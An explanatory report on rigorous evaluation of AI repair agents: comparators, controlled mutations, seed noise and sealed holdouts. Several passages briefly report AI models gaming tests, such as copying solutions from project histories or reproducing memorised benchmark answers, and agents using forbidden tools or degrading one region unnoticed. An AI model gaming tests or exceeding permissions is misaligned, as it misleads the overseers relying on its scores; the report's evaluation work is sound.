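Without tests, the methods had to rely on the model's own judgement of its work. Harness evolution did slightly worse on average than one attempt with the starting harness, and on GPT-5.4 it lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7. With tests, the methods could learn from failures and pick out an attempt that had passed. This inflates parallel sampling's pass@1 score, because its chosen answer is correct whenever any of its five attempts is. Pass@5 is the fairer comparison, and harness evolution trails parallel sampling by 3 points on that measure, compared with 12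 on pass@1.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with ten attempts. Harness scaling and parallel sampling both scored 73.6 without tests, while with tests harness scaling scored 90.5 and parallel sampling 88.7, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The results support the claim that changing the harness has no consistent advantage over trying again, but not the claim that it is always worse.

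This comparison leaves out one potential advantage of an evolved harness. Developers pay to evolve it once and can use it on every later task, whereas making five attempts costs five times as much as making one on every task. The fair test of that advantage is on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

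With 34 tasks and two runs, this result can rule out a large improvement but not a modest one, since one task is worth about 3 points. The reason for the result is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspect that the edits were shortcuts for particular tasks, but many of the edits they describe for harness evolution are general advice, such as producing output early and copying fragile files before changing them. Those edits better fit their other explanation, that a command line and a basic prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

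In games, by contrast, the simpler system did worse. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games in which the agent has to work out the rules, and the score compares its number of actions with a human's. Wang and colleagues started from a strong harness for these games and allowed 2,000 actions per game. With Claude Opus 4.8, sequential refinement scored an average of 43.3 over 25 games. An agent that could also keep and revise notes scored 59.3, and one that could change its whole harness scored 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2.

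Much of the benefit seems to have come from small programs the agents wrote for themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 per game and ran them about 132 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write a program to compare the symbols, it finished the game in 256 actions.

These gains came from harness scaling, which adapts the harness to one game at a time, so they don't show that a single evolved harness would work on new games. The two methods also had the same budget of game actions but not of computation, and an agent can think and inspect the screen without using actions. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, both methods had 12 hours, and harness scaling still scored higher, with 54.7 to 48.3 using Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.8 to 45.9 using GPT-5.4.

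A larger experiment suggests that a shared harness can carry over to new tasks after all. In *HARNESS COMPASS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 software-repair tasks and tested it on 450 others. Their method forbids edits that mention particular tasks, asks the agent where the harness got in its way, and improves the tools and the written guidance separately before merging them. GPT-5.4 solved 51.6 percent of the held-out tasks with the starting harness and 60.4 percent with the evolved one, a gain of about 40 tasks. Even if the two harnesses got different results on 30 percent of the tasks, the standard error would be only about 2.6 points, so the 8.8-point gain is unlikely to be luck.

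Zhang and colleagues also ran AHE, the evolution method that Wang and colleagues had tested with one component switched off. It solved 54.7 percent of tasks, a gain of 3.1 points. A gain of that size is 14 tasks out of 450 but only one out of 34, so the two studies may not disagree about AHE.

Zhang and colleagues compared HarnessCompass with the starting harness and with AHE, but not with repeated attempts, the comparator that Wang and colleagues asked for. If the evolved harness makes the model do more work on each task, a second attempt with the starting harness might recover some of the 8.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may have left more room for a harness to improve the results.

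The ablation added parts in a fixed order. The ban on task-specific edits brought the held-out score to 58.4, adding the agent's feedback lowered it to 55.8, and then adding the merging step raised it to 60.4. Merging was tested only with the feedback in place, so the results don't show whether it would have scored higher without the feedback. The three versions also ran for 2, 12 and 5 rounds of evolution, so their budgets differed.

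### Who should build the comparator

A comparator is *independent* when someone with no stake in the candidate builds or tunes it. The candidate's developers know how to improve it and have little reason to spend a week improving its rival. Even without dishonesty, that neglect can make the candidate look better than it is. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 recheck of seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with better reasoning in language models. The recheck found no such improvement, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than others had already published. Differences in prompt wording, length limits or the software that reads the answers can produce such gaps.

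A colleague from another team could build the repair agent's two-attempt comparator, with the same tuning budget as the candidate. The incumbent's developers know it best, but they may want it to win. The candidate's developers should be able to inspect the comparator for mistakes but not tune it.

Language models now make independent comparators much easier to build. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 prediction tasks from articles that introduced deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They gave Claude Opus 5 the training data and the test inputs, without the answers, and asked for a reasonable baseline. The model made five independent attempts at each task, writing one script per attempt. Each script could run for up to 30 minutes on an ordinary processor and could not use pretrained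 models. A separate program graded the predictions.

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Ellington and colleagues define *simple baseline strength* as

(baseline score − trivial score) / (deep-learning score − trivial score).

The trivial score comes from a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common answer. If that rule scores 50, the published method 90 and the baseline 86, the baseline's strength is (86 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 90 percent. At 100 percent, the baseline scores the same as the published method.

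The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5 percent and the mean was 85.7 percent. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. On nine tasks, a single attempt averaged 88 percent and five hours of repeated improvement averaged 96 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team could therefore get a useful comparator in under an hour.

These baselines are "simple" only in a loose sense. Limits on time and hardware kept them small, but 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. Another 23 attempts produced no score, and counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 percent. Ellington and colleagues also compared the baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the deep-learning methods. For most tasks, the model could read the score it had to beat, and some of the datasets may have been in its training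 data. All the tasks were predictions with known answers, so it remains untested how well a language model would build a rival to an agent.

### How common weak comparisons are

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 articles claiming that machine learning solves the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods, and found weak baselines in 60 of them (79 percent). That audit prompted Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, to check a related field, in which engineers compute where to place material to make a structure as stiff as possible.

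The published timings for one learned method, Optimize Any Topology, imply that it is 134 times as fast as classical optimization. Yang and Wang measured an advantage of 78.6 times on their own computer. The advantage fell to 18.6 times when they ran the same classical algorithm on a graphics processor with a faster equation solver. It fell again, to between 1.5 and 3.5 times, when they stopped the classical program as soon as its design was as good as the learned one. A second method was slower than the classical program on all six problems they tried. Of six further methods, two kept their advantage, one lost much of it, one became slower than its rival, and Yang and Wang could not compare the other two.

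Graph learning, which makes predictions about networks such as papers linked by citations, has similar problems. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1 percent of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper. A single weak entry in a long table puts a paper in that group, and the automatic extraction may have combined results from slightly different tests. The rate is lower among individual results, at most 29.6 percent on any dataset.

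Some expensive methods do outperform cheaper ones. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) compared cheap baselines with the best language-model results from three graph-learning studies on 24 tasks. One baseline, which combines word counts with a simple correction based on the labels of neighbouring items, came within 3 points of the language-model result or beat it on 15 tasks. But the language-model result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a statistical test was possible, and significantly worse on only one. A company could reasonably decide either way on whether the extra points are worth the money.

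These audits show that expert authors and reviewers often miss weak comparisons. They don't measure how common weak comparisons are inside companies, because they cover published work in a few fields and most failed candidates are never published.

### When the simple system has the unfair advantage

Defenders of a complicated method can make the same complaint about simple baselines. An auditor who tries ten simple systems on the test data and reports the best one has had ten chances to get a high score by luck, just as a developer who tries fifty prompts has had fifty. A baseline can also have been tuned more than the method it beats.

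Podstawski's procedure deals with most of this. Podstawski gave each of four baselines 50 tuning trials over a fixed range of settings, chose the settings on validation data, and reported all four baselines on every task instead of only the best one for each. Podstawski discloses that the rule of naming one representative for each type of baseline was made after a look at interim results, so the safeguard isn't perfect. The language-model score, by contrast, was the highest of several methods on the test data, which favours the language models.

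The complicated method can also be tuned on the test data. Podstawski found that the released code for one of the three studies chose its settings by test accuracy. Repeating that selection with simpler models raised their accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most. These gains are too small to explain most of the gaps, but they could decide a close comparison.

Other studies give the simpler system advantages that a user wouldn't have. Yang and Wang worked out when to stop the classical program only after the runs had finished, so their figures show its best case. Wang and colleagues used the tests to pick parallel sampling's answer, but a customer's software fault seldom comes with a complete set of tests. The results without tests better indicate what the repair agent's customers would get.

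The repair agent's developers can avoid these disputes by naming the two-attempt comparator in the promotion rule. They would also fix the number of tuning trials for each side, tune both only on the development tasks, and run both once on the holdout. If the candidate then solves 715 tasks and the comparator 712, the difference is too small to justify the review step on quality alone, though it doesn't prove the two are equally good. The choice then depends on which is cheaper to run and maintain.

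## Does the gain survive controlled changes to the system, the tasks and the settings?

Even if the repair agent's candidate also beats the two-attempt comparator, its lead could still depend on the wording of the fault reports, a lucky run, or tests that accept bad repairs. Developers check for this with *controlled mutations*, which are deliberate, recorded changes to a system, task or test, made to see whether the result changes as it should. They also run a *sensitivity analysis*, repeating the comparison under other reasonable settings to see whether the candidate still wins.

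### Change one part and predict the effect

The repair agent's developers believe that the review step works because its comments point out mistakes in the draft. To test this, they could run the review as usual but have the agent revise its draft without seeing the comments. The computation stays almost the same, and if the developers are right, the agent should no longer solve the 15 extra tasks. If it still solves 715 tasks, the comments aren't the reason for the gain. This experiment tests an explanation of how the review step works, which an ablation doesn't do.

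The prediction has to come before the result, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that runs experiments on navigation for a simulated four-legged robot. Each experiment changes one feature of a named earlier version. Before training starts, the system records what it expects and what result would refute the idea, and it can't edit either entry later. The experiments refuted roughly three quarters of its ideas.

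*AgentAssay* (2026) predicts that a good agent should do about as well when developers swap synonyms into its prompt or reorder the text, but should behave differently when they delete an instruction. If deleting the instruction changes nothing, either the agent was ignoring it or no test depended on it.

Agents predict what a change will fix much better than what it will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent repeatedly edited a harness and named which of 89 command-line tasks each edit would fix or break. It predicted about half of all the fixes, and 33.7 percent of the fixes it predicted happened, compared with 6.5 percent for random guesses. But it predicted only 11.1 percent of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate for random guesses. A developer who reruns only the tasks that a change is supposed to affect will therefore miss most of the damage.

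### Change the task and predict the answer

Suppose a fault report says that a shop should give a discount on orders of ten items or more. If the developers reword the report, the agent's repair should still pass the same tests. If they change the rule to *more than* ten items, a correct repair must not give the discount on an order of exactly ten. An agent that writes the same repair for both rules may be recalling a familiar solution instead of following the report.

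Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. It suits programs whose correct output is hard to know, because the tester only needs to know how two outputs should relate. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) credits the method to Chen and colleagues and notes that CheckList, a set of tests for language software, includes checks that an answer stays the same when it should.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 such rules to four language tasks, including answering questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Over 561,267 test runs, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 broke the rules in 18 percent of cases on average, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the study's software. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a rate of 80 percent for one rule.

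Some of these failures were not mistakes by the models. The researchers examined 937 of them by hand and found that 0 to 70 percent were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task. A paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, and two different answers can both be acceptable. The models are several generations old, so the 18 percent is a poor guide to current ones. The false alarms are likely to persist, because they come mostly from the ambiguity of language.

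To decide on promotion, the developers would run both systems on the altered tasks and compare the candidate's lead there with its lead on the originals. A faulty paraphrase hurts both systems, so it distorts the lead less than it distorts either score. If the candidate leads by 15 tasks on the original reports and trails by 20 on the reworded ones, its gain probably depends on the wording.

### Plant a defect and see whether the tests catch it

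A candidate can also win because the tests are weak. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming mail. When the researchers replaced the whole body of the function with a line that returns zero, the test still passed, because it used a case with nothing to process, where zero is the right answer. The reference tests, which checked that unread messages became read or that deleted ones disappeared, correctly failed.

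DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described this technique, *mutation testing*, in 1978. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the *mutation score* as the share of planted defects that make at least one test fail.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, used planted defects to examine SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults on which many companies compare repair agents. An agent's repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Li and colleagues made small changes to the correct repairs, and on 385 of the 500 tasks at least one altered repair still passed. They then used a language model to write stricter tests and kept a test only if it met three conditions:

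- The correct repair passes it.
- At least one of the altered repairs fails it.
- The correct repair still passes after a rewrite that leaves its behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables.

The last condition is a metamorphic test of the test itself, since a good test shouldn't depend on what a programmer calls a variable.

One of the faults was in Django, a tool for building websites. The correct repair changed how one function formats text and updated a second function that reads that text. An agent called Trae changed only the first function, and its repair passed the original tests because they never ran the second. Li and colleagues' new test caught the omission.

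The stricter tests lowered the success rates of the ten best agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percent and changed their ranking. A fall in that range would remove at least 29 of the repair agent's 700 solved tasks, about twice the candidate's lead. Some of the altered repairs may have been acceptable alternatives, and the stricter tests cover only 211 tasks, but those tasks make up 42 percent of a benchmark that people had already checked for quality.

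Tests of agents are especially likely to miss defects that give an agent too much freedom. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 defects in ten systems of cooperating agents. One defect removed a rule that barred an agent for general questions from changing seat bookings. Three simple sets of tests, modelled on common practice, caught between 40 and 56 percent of the defects that led an agent to use a forbidden tool. The best of the three caught every defect that took away a tool an agent needed. The results differ because a missing tool makes tasks fail, while an extra permission usually doesn't.

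A fourth set, which also asked agents to do the forbidden things, caught all of these defects, but only because the researchers counted just the defects it could expose. The percentages are rough because the other three sets only approximate real practice and all the agents ran on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Even so, if the repair agent must never edit files outside the project, some tests should ask it to do that.

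Developers can also test a grading model by giving it work with planted defects. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) warns that obvious defects make a grader look better than it is at finding subtle ones. Developers need to include sound work as well, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every defect. They can test the promotion rule by adding a harmful instruction to the incumbent's prompt and submitting the result as a candidate.

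### How much of the gain is seed noise

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. If developers train the same model twice with different seeds, the two versions get slightly different scores. The *seed noise*, σ, is the standard deviation of such scores. A gain much smaller than σ is hard to tell from luck.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a team of AI agents that try to improve a program through many short experiments. The system compares each candidate's score with the incumbent's and applies this rule:

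- If the gain is more than 2σ, it promotes the candidate.
- If the gain is positive but no more than 2σ, it reruns the candidate with a new seed and promotes it only if both runs beat the incumbent.
- If there is no gain, it rejects the candidate.

The reruns also provide the measurement of σ. Each one gives two scores for the same program, and the system calculates

σ = √(Σ*d*² / 2*n*),

where *d* is the difference between the two scores and *n* is the number of pairs. The 2 is there because each difference contains the noise of two runs. If three pairs differ by 0.0008, 0.0010 and 0.0012, σ is about 0.0007. The system needs at least three pairs before it uses the estimate, and it fixes σ after five so that later measurements can't change how it classified earlier candidates.

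This rule is looser than "two standard deviations" suggests. The incumbent's score is noisy too, so the difference between two equally good programs has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, and a candidate no better than the incumbent gains more than 2σ about 8 percent of the time. The second run also gives less protection than it seems to, because if the incumbent's score comes from one ordinary run, two runs of an equally good candidate will both beat it a third of the time. In practice the incumbent's score is often lucky, and so harder to beat, because the system promoted the incumbent for scoring well. Rerunning the incumbent with new seeds would help with both problems.

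In a test on training a small language model, the system accepted 7 changes in 93 experiments, though one of them only recalibrated the starting program's noise. The model's prediction error fell from 0.9777 to 0.9730, more than six times the seed noise of about 0.0007. Luck may explain some of the accepted changes, but it probably doesn't explain the total drop in error.

More seeds can also change which candidate wins. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had an AI agent design programs that steer a simulated spacecraft. They ran a fixed baseline with ten seeds to measure the noise, then reran the best candidates with ten fresh seeds. A candidate passed only if its average beat the baseline's by at least 2σ and it broke no safety limit on any seed.

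In one of Jain and Linares's two problems, a spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores were better. The best single run scored 0.33, but the same design averaged 0.61 over ten seeds. They chose a larger network that averaged 0.38 with a much smaller spread. In the other problem, the design with the best single run also no longer ranked first.

Their threshold worked because the baseline was weak. In the second problem, the baseline missed its target by an average of 4.04 metres, with a σ of 0.26, while the chosen design missed by only 0.101 metres, with a σ of 0.007. If that design became the incumbent and the developers kept the old σ, the next candidate would have to improve by 0.52 metres, which is impossible because only 0.101 metres of error remains. Developers should measure the noise again after each promotion, before they look at the next candidate.

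The repair agent doesn't need retraining, but it has the same problem because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The developers would run both systems several times on the same tasks and check that the lead remains when they average the results.

### Prompts, software, providers and time limits

Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* measures how much a model's score can change when the model stays the same. The research organisation ran some of these tests and collected other figures from companies. Its tests of hosting companies used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The last row of this table gives the results for one model, GLM-4.6, as described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

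| What changed | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond, with gpt-oss | Between 74 and 80 percent |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Software interface to the model | tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents | 23 points, according to the model's developer, MiniMax |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA-Diamond, with GLM-4.6 | About 80 percent at some companies, below 40 at others |

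The differences between prompts were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it reran the test without changes. The differences between hosting companies were much larger, but not all of them reflect the quality of the model's answers. Some companies cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer.

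A change in settings can alter the promotion decision only if it affects one system's score more than the other's. The repair agent's review step makes each task longer, so a shorter time limit or a provider that cuts off long answers would hurt the candidate more than the incumbent. A grading model that gives higher scores to long explanations could help the candidate instead. Epoch AI notes that the choice of a second model, which some tests use as a grader or a simulated customer, can have a sizable effect.

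The test setup can also inflate a score. The Decoder reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because the test files included each project's later history, where the model could read the solutions. If the developers had removed that history and rerun the test, the lead should have shrunk.

Ideally, developers change one setting at a time. One change to the strategy-game players gained 0.47 points in a short test with three seeds and a search budget of 100, but lost 0.69 points in a longer test with six seeds and a budget of 200. The extra search may have helped opponents find a reply, but the longer test also used different seeds and a different limit on game length. Luck could explain the whole reversal, since another change tested on three seeds had a margin of error of about 6 points. To find out whether the extra search mattered, the developers would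 have to repeat the short test with only the budget doubled, on enough seeds to detect a difference of about one point.

### When an average hides harm to one group

Even if a gain survives every change of settings, performance on one kind of task may have fallen. Suppose 80 of the repair agent's 1,000 tasks are database faults.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Incumbent solves | Candidate solves | Only candidate solves | Only incumbent solves |
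|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database faults | 80 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 24 |
| All others | 920 | 640 | 675 | 56 | 21 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 715 | 60 | 45 |

The candidate is better overall but much worse for customers with database faults. If the two systems handled those faults equally well, a split of 4 to 24 or worse against the candidate would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried to improve a computer model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns, so the agent looked for a formula that lowered the predictions. It produced an aggressive version and a gentler one.

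The aggressive version scored 0.6774 overall and the gentler one 0.6767, a difference well within the noise. But the aggressive version lowered the score for boreal forests, which do burn, by 0.086, while the gentler one lowered it by only 0.004. Improvements elsewhere offset the larger loss, so it didn't show in the average. A separate monitoring program that checked the regional results rejected the aggressive version and accepted the gentler one.

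The agent's instructions already required regional checks, but agents with the same instructions and no monitor still damaged the boreal regions. Breaking the results down therefore isn't enough unless the promotion rule specifies how to handle a loss. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clear example from a task where such a conflict was likely, so it doesn't show how often averages are misleading.

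Their audit also covers how the inputs that a candidate helps differ from those it harms. If the repair agent can recognise a database fault before it starts work, the company could keep the incumbent for those tasks and use the candidate for the rest. That combination would solve 735 of the 1,000 tasks in the table. The developers would have to test it as a new candidate because they designed it after seeing these results.

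### The objection that some variation will always fail

A developer whose candidate fails one of these checks may reply that any system fails if people try enough variations, and the arithmetic supports this. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly fails a good candidate 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. The false alarms in the metamorphic study show that some checks are much less reliable than that. A team can block any candidate by adding checks until one fails, or promote any candidate by dropping the checks it dislikes.

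The team should choose the variations, and how much loss it will tolerate on each, before anyone sees the results. For the repair agent, the list might look like this.

| Variation | The candidate fails if |
|---|---|
| Five fresh runs of both systems | Its average lead is zero or less |
| Reworded fault reports | It trails the incumbent by more than 20 tasks in 1,000 |
| A second hosting company | It trails by more than 20 tasks |
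| Half the time limit | It trails by more than 20 tasks |
| Database faults and five other named groups | It loses more than 10 tasks in any group of about 80 |
| Requests to edit files outside the project | It makes any such edit |

The tolerances have to allow for noise. The lead has a standard error of about 10 tasks, so a limit of 5 would often reject a good candidate by chance. The limit of 20 applies only to the altered conditions, and the candidate still has to win under the normal ones. It's also important to test the incumbent under the same variations, because a weakness that both systems share isn't a reason to keep the incumbent.

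The last row has no tolerance because it concerns a rule the agent must never break, so a single counterexample fails the candidate. Jain and Linares likewise judged accuracy by an average but required safety on every seed.

A fixed list of checks can miss a serious problem, and the candidate's developers might fill it with easy ones, so someone from outside the team could choose some of the variations. If a tester finds a failure that the list missed, the team can repeat that check on new tasks and add it to the list for later candidates. A failure that could cause severe harm, such as deleting a customer's files, should stop the promotion whether or not it was on the list.

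## How is a holdout kept sealed?

If the repair agent's candidate passes every check on the list, its developers can open the holdout. A holdout is *sealed* when its tasks, answers and detailed results stay hidden from any person or system that produces candidates. Setting tasks aside isn't enough, because information about them can still reach a candidate through its training data, similar tasks, the web, test scores or testing staff.

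### What the candidate may already have seen

Language models train on much of the public web, so a model's training data may include a published test task and its answer. People who publish tasks can put them in a password-protected file, which keeps out the programs that collect training data. They can also add a *canary string*, a unique run of random characters, so that model developers can find and remove any document containing it. Both methods depend on other people's cooperation, and the canary string fails if someone copies a task without it.

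A team can also split its data by date. If a model's training data ends in January, it can't include faults that programmers first reported and repaired in February. The team has to check the training cutoff again for every new model. If the candidate uses a newer model than the incumbent, the newer model's training data may include holdout tasks that the older model's doesn't.

Leaks can also come from the team's own data. Suppose the developers split past faults at random, and 100 of the 1,000 holdout tasks have a near-duplicate in the development set because a programmer made the same mistake in several files. The candidate solves 92 of those 100 tasks and the incumbent 70. On the other 900, the candidate solves 623 and the incumbent 630. The totals are still 715 and 700, but the candidate's whole lead comes from the near-duplicates. The developers can prevent most of these leaks by splitting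 by source, which means putting all of a project's faults on the same side of the split. They then search for code that still appears on both sides.

An agent with internet access can look up the repair, so testers restrict the network. In AA-Briefcase, an office-work test run by the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, agents have no internet connection and can use only the files supplied, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The supplied files may still contain the answer. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis dropped one coding benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an automated search for cheaper harnesses, avoids this in its development tasks by restoring each project to its state before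 the repair and hiding the accepted repair and its test from the agent.

### What scores and staff can give away

The organisers of ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, released 100,000 test images but kept the answers hidden. Teams could upload their predictions and receive a score at most twice a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit allowed about 48. They asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 percent against Google's 4.82, and nobody outside the team could tell how much of that lead came from the extra attempts. A submission limit therefore has to apply to the whole organisation, however many accounts it has.

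How much a developer learns from each submission depends on the reply. A list of right and wrong answers for 1,000 tasks contains up to 1,000 bits of information. A total score contains at most about 10 bits, because it has only 1,001 possible values, and a yes-or-no verdict contains at most one. Even a total can reveal individual answers, since a developer can change the agent's output on one task, resubmit and see whether the score changes. Error messages are worse, because the name of a failed test may show the developer what the repair should do.

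Liu and colleagues use the yes-or-no approach. They fix the harness and the acceptance rule, then test the harness on 11 tasks from EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks. They reject a harness that fails and don't send the result back to the search. They reserve another 40 tasks for the final evaluation. All 51 tasks are public, however, so this procedure keeps them out of the search but can't keep them out of the underlying model's training data.

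Liu and colleagues also report a "performance" version, which uses whichever of the four new mechanisms scored highest on its own. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 47.2, against 44.8 for the original harness. They chose this version after seeing the scores, so its gain is weaker evidence than the results for the full set of four, which they had fixed beforehand.

Staff who write or grade the tasks can leak them accidentally, for instance by advising a developer to look again at how the agent handles dates. The usual protection is to have another team or organisation hold the tasks and run the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers this to AI developers who volunteer their models, and its *FAQs* describe tests on blind data in a sequestered environment. Within a company, the team holding the tasks can keep them in separate storage and log everyone who opens them. An agent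 that proposes candidates should have no access to that storage and shouldn't write the tests that judge its own work.

### What a published hash proves

Even with a separate custodian, a sceptic may suspect that the developers changed the promotion rule after seeing the scores, or that the custodian replaced some tasks. The developers and custodian can use a *cryptographic hash* to prove that they didn't. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

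For the repair agent, the procedure would go as follows.

1. The developers write the plan, including the promotion rule, and fix the candidate. The custodian fixes the tasks and answers.
2. They add a long random string to each file. Without it, someone could work out a short plan by hashing versions with different thresholds until one matched.
3. They calculate the hashes and publish them on a site that records the date and that neither side controls.
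4. They run the test and then release the files with their random strings, so that anyone can recalculate the hashes and compare them.

A custodian who wants to reuse the tasks can hash each one separately with its own random string and later reveal only a few tasks. An auditor can check those tasks against the published list of hashes without seeing the others.

Matching hashes prove that the files haven't changed since they were hashed, but not that nobody had looked at them. A developer could read every holdout task, tune the candidate to them and only then publish the hashes, which would still match. A developer could also publish hashes of twenty plans and reveal only the one that worked, unless a public register shows all twenty. Developers can't hash the weights of a hosted model, so they can record only its version name.

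A hash also does not show that the custodian tested the candidate whose hash the developers published. Showing this requires evidence about the computer that ran the test. The Google DeepMind pilot described below used special hardware to provide that evidence.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults mentioned earlier, shows what can happen to an unsealed test. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects, so the correct repairs and the tests are on the web, even though the model isn't given them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it, for two reasons.

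OpenAI suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three reproduced the correct repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

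The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16 percent of the full set. The rate for the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 from those a model had trouble with.

Faulty tests and remembered answers make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description never mentions, a correct repair passes only if the model remembers the answer. By then the best score was 80.9 percent, and about 16 percent of the tasks were faulty, so models had little room left to improve without relying on remembered answers.

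OpenAI recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' success rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

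If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 percent, so a score of 80.3 percent includes passes on broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, while others require details that a model would have to guess or remember. Better secrecy might have kept models from remembering those details, but it wouldn't have fixed the tests.

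### Artificial Analysis makes most of its index private

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On 4 September 2026, it doubled the weight of private test sets to 40 percent to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 followed on 27 October, and Artificial Analysis announced that most of the index now used private data (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Chinese news site IT之家 puts the share at 60 percent (*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

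"Private" data can mean whole tasks or only their solutions. For AutomationBench, which tests office software tasks, Artificial Analysis uses 657 tasks that the benchmark's makers have not released. For CritPt, a physics benchmark, it counts hidden solutions as private data. ImageNet similarly hid its answers.

The switch to private data is not the only possible reason the ranking changed. Claude Fable 5.1 led the index in September, and Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at its launch. Opus 5.5 may simply be a newer model, since Artificial Analysis' September announcement mentions Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, within version 5, so the switch to private data can't have caused that change.

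The gap between the leader and the best *open-weight* model, meaning one that anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 interprets this as a sign that public test scores had been inflated. The 12-point gap is between Opus 5.5, at 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available. The best models already available to download scored 32.

Some of the earlier scores may well have been inflated. But version 5 also gave more weight to long agent tasks and changed how some answers are graded, and weaker models may fall further behind on harder work. To isolate the effect of secrecy, Artificial Analysis could test the same models on public and private tasks of the same type and difficulty. If open-weight models trailed by 3 points on the public tasks and 12 on the private ones, leakage would be the likely explanation.

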